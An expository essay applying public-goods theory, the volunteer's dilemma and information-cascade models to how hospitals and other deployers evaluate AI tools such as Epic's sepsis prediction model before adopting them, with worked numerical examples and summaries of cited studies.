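# Free riding and information cascades in evaluating AI systems before adoption

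## What does a deployer learn by evaluating an AI system, and who else can use the result?

Before adopting an AI system, an organisation can test it, rely on tests that others have made, or follow the example of earlier adopters. The theory of public goods explains why people tend to contribute too little to things that benefit everyone, and a published test result benefits everyone who reads it. The theory of information cascades explains how sensible people who observe earlier choices can all end up making the same wrong one. Together, these theories suggest that adopters of AI may test too little and copy too much.

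A hospital choosing a sepsis alarm faces the decision in a fairly simple form. Sepsis is the organ damage that follows when the body's response to an infection goes wrong, and patients treated early are more likely to survive. Epic Systems, an American company that makes electronic patient records, offers its customers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. It released a second version in 2022, and by August 2025 it counted 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, using that version. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), nobody had yet reported an outside test of it across several health systems. They then ran one, described in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

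In the autumn of 2025, a hospital that runs Epic's records software but has not switched on the new model can do its own evaluation, for example with a silent trial. The model scores real patients for some months without the scores being shown to doctors or nurses, and analysts then compare the scores with the patients who turned out to have sepsis. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) recommends such a trial as an intermediate step because it tests the data feeds and workflow along with the model, without affecting patients' care. The trial requires money, skilled analysts and enough sepsis cases for a meaningful comparison, which small hospitals often lack.

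The hospital can instead wait for somebody else's result. Here the wait would have been short, because Wong and colleagues published in February 2026, with data on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The hospital's only loss would have been going without the new model over the winter.

Or it can copy. Hundreds of hospitals already use the thing, so switch it on.

Here Epic is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. An independent evaluation is a test by anyone other than the developer, so a hospital's own silent trial counts as one, and so does a test by a university or a government agency. The roles overlap in practice. Most of the researchers on the 2026 test worked at the four health systems that had deployed the model, and their data come from the months right after each one switched it on. They would have preferred to run both versions silently first, but their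 hospitals depended on the alerts. The alerts chiefly affect patients, who can be harmed by a missed case or a needless course of antibiotics and have no say in the purchase. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, complain that patients and frontline clinicians rarely help to design the standard tests either.

### What an evaluation can cover

A deployer first learns how accurate the system is. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a patient who has the condition a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The new sepsis model got between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems, which is good. But nurses have to respond to alerts, and the AUROC doesn't measure what share of those alerts are correct. When Wong and colleagues set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis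 cases, only 13% to 26% of the patient encounters it flagged were really sepsis.

An evaluation can also look for specific ways a system fails. The new model gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count has come back. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model could score them reliably, compared with about 10% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The older version had a different weakness because it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alarm based partly on that order may give the doctor little new information.

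Bias testing checks whether a system serves some groups worse than others. Wong and colleagues split their results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures. Security testing examines how someone could break or misuse the system. It probably matters less for a score inside a hospital's own records than for a chatbot that takes text from strangers.

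Buyers may find the effect on staff workload hardest to judge from a brochure. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next twelve hours, staff at the four systems would have had to handle between 21 and 35 alerts. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for a few hours, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

Even a thorough evaluation before adoption doesn't show whether patients do better, which is what the hospital most wants to know. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, point out that none of the usual methods of assessing AI, such as benchmarks, attacks by hired testers or audits, can measure this, because doing so requires a comparison group. A tool may work as designed without improving patients' outcomes, for instance because doctors ignore it. The 2026 sepsis test recorded how many patients died at each site, but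 its design could not show whether the model changed that number.

### General and local results

Some of an evaluation's findings are general results, meaning they hold wherever the system is used. The clearest one in the sepsis case is that the new version beat the old one at all four health systems, on every measure and at every alarm setting. More than a hundred organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, and each could use that finding as it stood, without running its own evaluation.

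Other findings are local because they depend on one deployer's patients, data or routines. A hospital cannot get them from a study that did not include it. The alarm setting that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital like Michigan that used Emory's setting would miss many of the patients it meant to catch, and a hospital like Emory that used Michigan's would overwhelm its nurses with alerts. The median warning time before the onset of sepsis also differed, from about two hours at Emory to about ten at Oregon Health & Science University.

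The older version of the model shows how widely performance can vary between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, including a study of nine hospitals. In that study, the AUROC of the old sepsis model ranged from 0.54 at one hospital, barely better than chance, to 0.72 at two others. The University of Michigan's summary of the study, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to detect in people who are already very sick.

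In that last finding, each hospital's score is local, but the pattern behind the scores may well be general, and a cancer hospital that reads about it has good reason to expect trouble. So if enough sites publish their local results and someone works out why they differ, other deployers can better guess how the system will perform for them, though only general results carry over fully.

General results also come with conditions that are easily lost when hospitals share them. All four health systems tuned the new model on their own past patients before using it, so their test doesn't show how the untuned model performs. Older findings become outdated when a new version is released. Results also depend on how the tester defined sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the old version at Michigan, compared with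 the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Yet according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team acknowledged that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and of little meaning to a hospital or its patients.

It seems the hospital can sometimes trust the developer's figures. Epic also sells a score that predicts which patients are about to get much worse, and the outside tests that Patel and colleagues pooled gave 0.79 for it, close to Epic's own 0.80. For the old sepsis model, the outside tests gave 0.65. A hospital that believed Epic would have been right about one product and badly wrong about the other, and it would have needed someone's independent test to know which figure to trust.

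### The economic terms

A general result is a public good once it is published. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good as one that people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can practically be kept from using. A thousand hospitals can read the sepsis test results without making them less useful to any other hospital.

If the same result is put behind a members' login, it becomes a club good, which any number of members can still use but outsiders cannot. Epic's own figures for the new sepsis model were close to a club good in 2025. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people at the company as their source. Whether outsiders can be excluded depends on law and technology, and for AI systems it also depends on contracts. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence for a generative AI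 platform that forbade it any "test or review" of the product, before last-minute negotiations removed the restriction. Such a clause does more than limit who can see a result, since it stops the buyer from producing one.

Free riding means benefiting from what others pay for without contributing. The hospital that waits for the published test and then acts on it is free riding, though this isn't dishonest. If every hospital waits, no test is published and no hospital can free ride. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the same encyclopedia, treats this as a free rider problem without any free riding. It is a worse outcome than one hospital running the test and others free riding on it.

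An information externality is the benefit or harm that one party's choice causes others by changing what they can learn. A hospital that publishes the results of its silent trial helps other hospitals. A hospital that adopts a system because others have does a small harm, since it adds to the number of users without giving later hospitals any new evidence.

A private signal is evidence that only one deployer holds. The result of a hospital's silent trial is a private signal as long as it stays in the quality department. Other hospitals can see whether the hospital switched the model on, and may try to guess the result from that.

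A herd is a run of identical choices, whatever its cause. Hospitals might all adopt sepsis alarms because clinical guidelines strongly recommend screening, because the alarm comes from the company that already keeps their records, or because each hospital tested the model and it worked. So widespread adoption does not show that any hospital copied another.

An information cascade is one cause of herding. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a situation in which someone's best choice does not depend on their private signal. Suppose the hospital's silent trial is mildly discouraging, but three respected hospitals nearby have adopted the model. It may reasonably suppose that at least some of them adopted after good trials, and that those trials outweigh its own poor one, so it adopts. It would also have adopted after a good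 trial, so the next hospital, which sees four adopters, can learn nothing from the fourth. In the simplest formal model, two adoptions in a row are enough to start a cascade.

### Two separate worries

Deployers may carry out too few evaluations, and they may treat early adopters' choices as evidence when those choices were based on very little information. People tend to conflate these two problems, but one can occur without the other.

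Suppose hospitals ignore what other hospitals buy and read only published tests. Other hospitals' purchases can't mislead them, but there may still be too few tests, because each hospital would rather read a study than pay for one. If the only published study comes from a hospital with fairly healthy patients, a second study from a cancer hospital might be worth far more to the other hospitals combined than it costs, yet no single hospital would have enough reason to fund it.

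Suppose silent trials cost nothing and every hospital runs one, but none publishes its results. The first two hospitals happen to get flattering results and switch the model on. The third gets a poor result, weighs it against two adoptions, and adopts the model too. All later hospitals do the same, whatever their own trials show. Together, the hundreds of trials would settle whether the model is any good, but the whole group has acted on the first two. Every hospital evaluated the model properly and reasoned soundly, but none saw the others' results. Bikhchandani and colleagues also distinguish this failure, in which people hold plenty of information that their choices do not pass on, from the one in which they produce too little new information.

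Most adopters may have followed a few early ones, so a careful hospital gives less weight to the number of adopters. Copying can get worse when hospitals instead count each adopter as a separate favourable test. The figure of 731 hospitals is easy to misread this way. Those hospitals belong to 95 organisations, and if each organisation chose once for all its hospitals, the figure represents at most 95 decisions. It also does not show how many of the 95 organisations tested the model before deciding.

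The two problems can also make each other worse, because a hospital that expects to follow the crowd whatever its trial shows has no reason to pay for the trial. They still need different remedies. Funding more trials would help hospitals that are all waiting for someone else to go first, but it would do little for hospitals that already run trials and keep the results private, because they need a reason to publish.

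## Why might each deployer pay for too little evaluation?

A hospital that runs a silent trial and publishes the result pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a shared good like this a group should buy. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive his condition for two people, Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. Each would give up some private spending for a slightly larger flat, and they should keep adding space until the two amounts add up to the cost of the extra space. A person buying bread only has to compare the price with what the bread is worth to him, because nobody else eats it.

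For evaluation, the condition means that hospitals should pay for more or better testing as long as the extra benefit to all of them together exceeds the extra cost. A hospital acting alone stops when the extra cost exceeds the extra benefit to itself. These two stopping points can be very far apart, as a made-up example shows.

### Fifty hospitals and one tool

Suppose fifty hospitals are each considering the same AI tool, which has a 0.6 chance of being good. A good tool is worth $300,000 to each hospital that adopts it, and a bad one costs each adopter $300,000. The tool is either good at every hospital or bad at every hospital, so what one hospital learns about it applies to all of them.

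A hospital that adopts the tool without evaluating it has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 300 = 60. Not adopting pays zero, so the hospital adopts. A perfect evaluation would let it adopt only a good tool, which raises the expected payoff to 0.6 × 300 = 180. The evaluation is worth the difference, 120, to one hospital. All of that value comes from avoiding a bad tool, because the hospital would have adopted a good one anyway. The same evaluation is worth 6,000 to fifty hospitals together.

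If the test costs 130, a hospital that pays for it ends up 10 worse off than if it had adopted blind, because the test is worth only 120 to it. All fifty therefore adopt blind and expect 3,000 in total. If one hospital ran the test and published the result, the fifty could expect 50 × 180 − 130 = 8,870, nearly 6,000 more. At any cost between 120 and 6,000, no hospital will pay for the test even though the group would gain from it.

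Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make this argument about benchmarks, the standard tests that people use to compare AI systems. In their model, a private benchmark producer captures only a fraction of the value it creates and stops investing when its share of the extra value no longer covers the extra cost. Any fraction below one leads to too little investment, and in the hospital example the fraction is one fiftieth. The conclusion follows from the assumption that producers can't collect the full value, so it gives the direction of the shortfall but not its size.

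Real tests are also sometimes wrong, which makes each hospital less willing to pay for one. Suppose the test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the tool is good or bad. A hospital that follows it adopts a good tool with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so its expected payoff is 120. That is only 60 more than from adopting without a test, so this test is worth half as much as a perfect one. Even at a cost of 100, no single hospital would buy it, though it is worth 3,000 to all fifty hospitals together.

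### Waiting for a volunteer

If the perfect test's cost fell to 100, each hospital would rather pay for it than see all fifty adopt blind, since it would come out 20 ahead. But it would come out 120 ahead if another hospital paid. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this kind of situation the volunteer's dilemma and gave it its standard model. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) points out that no choice is best regardless of what the others do, yet everyone loses if everyone leaves the job to someone else.

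Assume that the hospitals all decide at once, without talking to each other, and that any result is published. (Real hospitals can also wait and watch, which a later section takes up.) A hospital that evaluates gets 180 − 100 = 80 for certain. A hospital that doesn't gets 180 if at least one other hospital evaluates, and 60 if none does. If all the hospitals behave alike, they can't all evaluate, because each would then want to stop, and they can't all refrain, because each would then want to start. The only stable pattern is for each to evaluate with some probability p that makes the two options equally good. That requires the chance that none of the other N − 1 hospitals evaluates to equal 100/120, the cost divided by the benefit:

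(1 − p)^(N−1) = cost/benefit

The chance that nobody at all evaluates includes the hospital itself as well, so it is

(1 − p)^N = (cost/benefit)^(N/(N−1))

The chance that no hospital runs the test is about 69% with two hospitals and about 83% with fifty. Each hospital evaluates with a probability of one in six when there are two, but below 0.4% when there are fifty, and this drop slightly outweighs the larger number of hospitals that might test. Most of the increase in the chance of no test comes with the first few hospitals, since that chance can't rise above 100/120 however many join. The cost of the test matters more than the number of hospitals. If the test cost 12 instead of 100, the chance that none of the fifty ran it would be just under 10%.

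Other equilibria look much better. In these, one hospital evaluates and the other forty-nine don't. The evaluator would lose 20 by stopping, and none of the others would gain by starting. The fifty hospitals expect 8,900 in total. But any of them could be the evaluator, and each would prefer that another hospital did it. Hospitals that talk to each other could draw lots or settle on an obvious candidate. If evaluation costs 130, even this fails, because the chosen hospital would do better to adopt blind.

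The largest deployer is often the obvious one to pay for an evaluation. The economist Mancur Olson (2008), in *collective action*, explains that the party with the greatest demand for a shared good may buy some of it alone, leaving the smaller parties no reason to buy any. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". Suppose ten of the fifty hospitals belong to one system that decides for all of them. The perfect test is worth 1,200 to that system, so it would pay 130 whatever the others did. Even an owner of two hospitals would pay, as the test is worth 240 to them. This is somewhat reassuring in the sepsis case, where the organisations using Epic's new model have nearly eight hospitals each on average.

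The large buyer also stops evaluating too early. The ten-hospital system buys the test that is right 80% of the time, which costs 100 and is worth 600 to it. A second, independent test of the same quality would add 9.6 per hospital, mainly by identifying good tools that the first test wrongly failed. That is worth 96 to the system, just under the cost, so the system, Olson's large user, won't buy it. The second test is worth 480 to all fifty hospitals together, so it clearly meets Samuelson's condition and should be provided.

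Redistributing money among deployers may not fix this. According to *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), a small shift of wealth among people who already contribute to a public good leaves the total unchanged. A larger shift can change who contributes, and therefore the total. The paper also analyses how much private contributions fall when a government provides the good itself. Such a fall is a problem for any public funder of evaluations that a large hospital system would have paid for anyway.

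### Do people volunteer as rarely as the theory implies?

In experiments, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory implies, but that cases with no volunteer became rarer. Their model explains this by allowing for randomness in people's choices. If everyone has at least a small chance of volunteering for whatever reason, somebody in a large group probably will.

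Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested much larger groups. Each of her 648 participants chose once whether to volunteer. One volunteer was enough to earn everyone in the group 10 euros, and each volunteer paid either 5 or 8 euros. The higher cost gives a cost-to-benefit ratio close to the one in the hospital example. At that cost, only 41% of the groups of three had a volunteer, but every group of fifteen or more had one. In the largest high-cost group, about seventeen of the 92 people (18%) volunteered, although one would have been enough and the theory predicts a rate of about 0.2%.

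So the 83% figure is fragile. If each of the fifty hospitals had a 5% chance of running the test out of conscientiousness, habit or curiosity, the chance that at least one ran it would be 92%.

It is less clear how far this applies to hospitals. Eight euros is far less than the cost of a trial lasting several months, and a hospital's finance committee would have to approve spending meant to benefit others. In the laboratory, the benefit of volunteering reached the whole group automatically, but a hospital that has paid for a test must also decide to publish the results, and someone has to write them up.

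The purpose of the work seems to matter as well. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to rate comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer from each team to do another round. If anyone agreed, the whole team got a bonus. Between 51% and 55% agreed, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. When the researchers told another set of workers that the extra work had no use beyond the money, team size did make a difference. Hospital staff who test a sepsis alarm have an obvious purpose, but a firm choosing software to sort its invoices may be closer to the workers who were told the extra work had no other use.

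### Harm to people outside the hospital

So far the hospital has borne the full loss from a bad tool. Suppose instead that a bad tool does 600 of damage at each hospital, split equally between the hospital and its patients. The hospital still expects to gain 60 from blind adoption, but the expected value for society is 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 600 = −60. If fifty hospitals adopt blind, their combined expected gain is 3,000 and their patients' expected loss is 6,000.

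This would happen even if there were only one hospital in the world, so free riding is not the cause. The hospital would refuse to pay 130 for a test worth 120 to it, although the test would improve the expected outcome for the hospital and its patients together by 240.

Liability is the usual remedy. If the hospital had to compensate its patients in full, a bad tool would cost it 600. Adopting the tool without test results would then lose it 60 on average, so it would no longer do so. A perfect test would be worth 180 to the hospital, its entire expected gain from the tool, so it would pay the 130 if it couldn't get the result another way.

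Liability also reduces free riding, but only somewhat. With fifty hospitals, a test costing 100 and published results, it lowers the chance that nobody evaluates from 83% to about 55%. If the test costs more than 180, no hospital will run it, though the fifty together would gain 9,000 from having it. Liability also changes what happens when nobody runs the test. All fifty hospitals would otherwise use the tool, which may well be bad. Under liability none of them uses it, though it is probably good, so patients avoid its errors but also go without its help.

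If the law required each of the fifty hospitals to run its own test at a cost of 130, together they would spend 6,500 and expect a net benefit of 2,500. That is far better than blind adoption once patients' losses are counted, but far worse than the 8,870 expected from a single published test. The law could instead let a hospital rely on another's published result, but then each would again have a reason to wait for another to test first.

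Much of the pressure on US hospitals to test AI comes from advice. A task force of the Minnesota Medical Association (2026) notes that no national policy guides the adoption of AI that doesn't count as a medical device, and that many tools with possible clinical uses fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's oversight. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) recommends that health care organisations require validation and bias-testing data from vendors and keep testing after deployment.

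In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, called for laws to shield doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Its policy would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). This makes economic sense because the party that chooses the tool can also test it first. The association's framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*), which pass the cost of a claim from one party to a contract to the other. The party that escapes the cost has less reason to look for faults.

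The association also wants the law to make AI companies disclose their products' limitations and performance data. This would do more to reduce free riding than liability can, because fifty hospitals could read the same disclosure and none of them would have to volunteer to collect the data.

Liability may even discourage hospitals from publishing their evaluations. If a hospital publishes a mediocre result and keeps using the tool, a patient who later sues could use that result as evidence. The hospital's safest course may be to test privately, or to do what most other hospitals do and cite their practice if challenged.

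### Reasons to expect more testing than this

The free-riding argument assumes that a hospital can read other hospitals' results, but often it can't. When results are secret, each hospital has to buy its own test or go without. At a cost of 100 per test, all fifty buy one, spending 5,000 in total to learn a single fact. Judged by spending, that is far too much evaluation.

The table compares this with the other outcomes, all at a cost of 100 and without liability. The last column subtracts the 300 that patients lose at each hospital that adopts a bad tool.

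| What the hospitals do | Tests paid for | Expected total for the hospitals | Total after patients' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopt blind | 0 | 3,000 | −3,000 |
| All decide at once, with results published | 0.2 on average | 4,000 | about −1,000 |
| Each tests in secret | 50 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| One tests and publishes | 1 | 8,900 | 8,900 |

The hospitals do as well in the second row as in the third. In the volunteer's dilemma each hospital is indifferent between evaluating and not, so it can expect only the 80 it would get by paying for its own test. Diekmann called the payoffs from this equilibrium very low. Patients, though, do much better under secrecy, because every hospital tests the tool and none adopts a bad one. Publishing results is a great improvement if some hospital reliably does the test, but it can make things worse if every hospital takes it as a reason not to test.

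This defence of secrecy works only while the test is cheap enough for one hospital to buy alone. At a price of 130, no hospital buys it, whether or not the results can be kept secret. It is also hard to find out how much testing is duplicated, since hospitals that keep their results private have little reason to announce their tests. Some of the duplication would be useful anyway, because any one test can be wrong and a hospital's own test also covers its own patients.

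Going first can also bring its own rewards. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) looked for people who would rather do a good deed themselves than have someone else do it. In their experiment, one member of each group missed out on a 10-dollar bonus, and any other member could volunteer to give up a small sum to help. Volunteers got no money in return, so their position was like that of the hospital that faces a cost of 130, or worse. When helping cost 1 dollar, an estimated 22% were of this type if helpers were anonymous and 36% if the experimenters promised to identify the helper to the room. At a cost of 4 dollars the figures were 15% and 19%, a difference small enough to be chance.

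Recognition, then, may encourage cheap contributions more than expensive ones, and silent trials are expensive. But some hospitals get much more recognition from a test than others. A university hospital employs researchers whose careers depend on publishing, and it may regard a multi-site study as part of its normal work. At least three of the four health systems in the 2026 sepsis test belong to universities. Ordinary hospitals can't expect the same benefit, and their patients often differ from those at university hospitals.

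Commercial advantage is less helpful because it encourages private testing, the case in the third row of the table. If a hospital tests a tool, finds it bad, and learns that a rival is about to buy it, the hospital gains from having done the test but not from telling the rival.

The developer sells to all fifty hospitals, so it might care about all fifty benefits. Suppose that it doesn't yet know whether its tool is good, and that it can raise its price to the most the hospitals will pay. For an untested tool it can add 60 per hospital, or 3,000 in all. If it commits itself to a test that the hospitals trust, it can add 300 per hospital whenever the tool passes, which comes to 0.6 × 15,000 = 9,000 on average. The test is therefore worth 6,000 to the developer, the same as it was worth to the fifty hospitals together. In this idealised case the developer would pay for every test that meets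 Samuelson's condition.

Developers do have strong reasons to test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how customers and investors choose partly by benchmark scores, which gives companies a reason to do well on them. It also notes that leading developers tie release decisions to their own capability thresholds, and that European Union law requires evaluations of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. But much of this testing measures a model's general abilities or dangers, whereas a hospital wants to know how often an alarm will be right. The pricing argument also depends on the developer committing itself before it sees the result, because a developer that knows its tool is bad earns more by selling it untested at the lower price.

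## How can copying earlier adopters lead everyone to the wrong choice?

Hospitals that see one another's choices but not one another's results can all adopt the wrong tool, even when testing is free. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates the problem with two neighboring restaurants, A and B.

Suppose a hundred people choose, one after another, between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows beforehand that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, all the tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. The one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person has a tip for B but can work out that the first person's tip was for A. The two tips cancel out, leaving the 51% chance, so she goes to A as well. She would have done so with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice.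 He faces the same problem she did, and so does everyone after him. All hundred eat at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

The second person does the best she can for herself, but her choice harms the 98 people behind her, who would have learned her tip if she had acted on it. Banerjee calls this harm the herd externality.

### Three hospitals decide in turn

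In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently built a model that fits a yes-or-no purchase, such as a hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI tool. The tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and the loss from adopting a bad tool equals the gain from adopting a good one. A hospital therefore adopts if it thinks the tool is more likely good than bad, and tosses a coin if the odds are even. Each hospital runs a free silent trial, whose result is correct with probability p and independent of the other trials. The hospitals decide in a fixed order, and each sees all the earlier decisions but none of the earlier trial results.

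Let p be 0.7. Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that the tool is good divided by the probability that it is bad. A good trial result multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and a bad result divides them by the same number.

The first hospital starts from odds of 1, so it adopts after a good result and refuses after a bad one, and the second hospital can infer the result from the decision. If the first hospital adopts, the second starts from odds of 2.33. If its own result is good, the odds rise to 5.4 and it adopts. If its own result is bad, the odds return to 1 and it tosses the coin.

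Suppose the second hospital adopts too. The third knows that the first had a good result, and that the second had either a good result or a bad one followed by a coin toss that favored adopting. If the tool is good, the probability of two adoptions is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. If the tool is bad, it is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. The odds that the tool is good are therefore 0.595/0.195, or about 3.05. If the third hospital's own trial goes badly, the odds fall to 1.31, which still means a 57% chance that the tool is good. The third hospital therefore adopts whatever its own trial shows, which starts a cascade.

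The fourth hospital sees three adoptions but knows that the third carries no information. Its odds before looking at its own trial are therefore still 3.05, so it adopts whatever the trial shows, as does every later hospital. Two refusals at the start set off a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two hospitals disagree, their results must have differed, so the third starts again from odds of 1. In general, a cascade starts as soon as one choice leads the other by two hospitals.

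### How often the crowd is right

The first two hospitals start a correct cascade with probability p(p+1)/2 and a wrong one with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2. With probability p(1−p) they start neither, and the next two hospitals face the same chances again. Adding up all the rounds gives

P(correct cascade) = p(p+1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If each hospital's own trial is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the chance that a cascade settles on the right choice is 0.595/0.79, or about 75%. Cascades usually start quickly. The chance that ten hospitals decide without starting one is about 0.04%. Copying makes a hospital right only about five percentage points more often than relying on its own trial would.

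If the hospitals published their results instead, later ones could simply go with the majority of trials. The table compares the two.

| Accuracy of one trial | Correct cascade, any number of hospitals | Majority of 3 published trials | Majority of 25 published trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 65% | 85% |
| 70% | 75% | 78% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% | over 99.9% |

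Three hospitals that publish their evaluation results help later adopters more than a thousand that only let others see what they bought. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that observing choices gives less than half the improvement that published results would, however accurate the results are.

The crowd's choice depends heavily on luck. If four trials come out good, good, bad, bad, every hospital ends up with the tool, but if the same results arrive in the opposite order, none does. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) suggest tonsillectomy as a possible example. In 1938, surgeons in some English regions removed tonsils at half the national rate and in others at three times that rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was a difference in medical opinion. The example fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because local training or habit could produce the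 same regional differences.

### Slightly better leaders and early reports

Now suppose the first hospital is a university hospital whose trial is right 71% of the time, while every other hospital's trial is right 70% of the time. If the second hospital's result conflicts with the first one's decision, it no longer tosses a coin. It follows the first hospital, whose evidence is slightly better, and so does every hospital after it. All the hospitals' choices now depend on one trial and are right 71% of the time, down from 75%.

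If the leader's trial were right only 69% of the time, the second hospital would follow its own result whenever the two conflicted. Later hospitals could then infer both results from the two decisions, and by the same arithmetic the long-run accuracy would be about 80%. In this example, a leader helps the other hospitals only if its accuracy is above 75% or slightly below theirs. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their review that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, as some courts in the US Navy still do. Among hospitals, those with the most research staff tend to decide early instead, and the others know this.

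A public report can reduce accuracy just as a slightly better leader can. Suppose a benchmark score comes out before any hospital decides, and it is right about the tool 71% of the time. The first hospital then follows the benchmark even if its own trial contradicts it, and so does every later hospital, so no trial ever affects a decision. Long-run accuracy falls from 75% to 71%, even though every hospital has more information than it would without the benchmark.

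A public report that is barely more accurate than chance can leave later adopters worse off. The 1992 paper gives an example with private signals of three strengths and a public signal that is right 51% of the time. Without the public signal, the first person refuses only on the worst private signal, so a refusal reveals that signal to the second person. With it, the first person sometimes refuses on the middle signal too, so the second person can't tell which signal led to the refusal. This lowers the second person's expected gain by about a quarter.

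Before a cascade starts, a weak report can crowd out information that others would have learned from adopters' decisions. Once a cascade has started, others learn nothing new from those decisions, so a report of any quality benefits everyone. A weak benchmark is therefore most harmful on the day a product launches, which is when developers usually publish one. A very accurate report helps whenever it arrives.

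Banerjee concludes from this that people who don't yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. If nine hospitals committed to a decision before learning what the others had decided, the tenth could infer the results of nine independent trials from their decisions, and the majority would be right 90% of the time. Each of the nine would give up a few points of accuracy, which is small compared with what the others gain. Persuading the nine to publish their trial results would be simpler.

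### One finding can break a cascade

Five hundred adoptions in a cascade are no stronger evidence than the first two, so the cascade is fragile. If each hospital's own trial is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the odds that the system is worth adopting stay at 3.05 to 1 however many hospitals follow. One published bad result from an equally accurate trial cuts them to 1.31 to 1. The next hospital that gets a bad result of its own then refuses the system, and later hospitals can again learn from its decision. The published trial would have this effect even if it were right only slightly more than 57% of the time.

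Breaking a cascade doesn't always reverse it. If the tool is bad, one adverse report at p = 0.7 turns the crowd against it about 62% of the time, and otherwise adoption soon resumes. If the tool is good and the report is mistaken, the crowd turns against it about 11% of the time. Occasional reports over time work much better than a single one. According to the 1992 paper, when signals are right 75% of the time, the chance of a correct cascade by the thousandth person is 81% without public reports, 86% with an average of one report per thousand people, and 98% with an average of ten.

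Even a suspicion that something has changed can break a cascade. In another example from that paper, the signals are right 90% of the time, and after a hundred people have chosen there is a 5% chance that the right choice switches. The crowd changes its behaviour more than 9% of the time, because nobody was very sure of the old choice. A new version of an AI system is a similar change, and a hospital that treats the update as a new product has reason to look at its own trial again.

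But the model describes hospitals that have yet to decide. A hospital that has already installed a tool has trained its staff and connected its data, so it may not remove the tool even after a report that would have put it off buying. According to *Informational Cascades in It Adoption*, an article written for managers of information technology, a cascade is also much harder to stop where a product becomes more useful as more organisations adopt it. The old version of Epic's sepsis model may be an example of adoption that is hard to reverse. Many organisations were still using it years after it did badly in a 2021 test, though some of them may have had good local results.

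### Strong evidence, hidden refusals and pilots

The basic model's result depends on the assumption that no trial is ever strong enough to outweigh two adoptions. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that wrong herds can arise only if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. Without such a limit, some hospital will eventually have evidence that justifies going against the others, and they can infer from its decision that its evidence was strong. Each further adoption also becomes slightly informative, because it shows that one more hospital found no reason to refuse.

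AI systems probably meet this condition only halfway. A trial can produce overwhelming evidence against a tool, for instance if an alarm stays silent before deaths that a good alarm would have caught. It can hardly produce overwhelming evidence in favour, because a clean trial doesn't rule out a rare failure. If a tool fails badly once in 10,000 patients, a trial with 1,000 patients has about a one in ten chance of including such a failure. So a lone dissenter can in principle correct a crowd that wrongly adopts a tool, but the crowd may wait a long time for one, and a crowd that wrongly refuses a tool may never get one. The 2021 review adds that very slow learning can look exactly like learning that has stopped.

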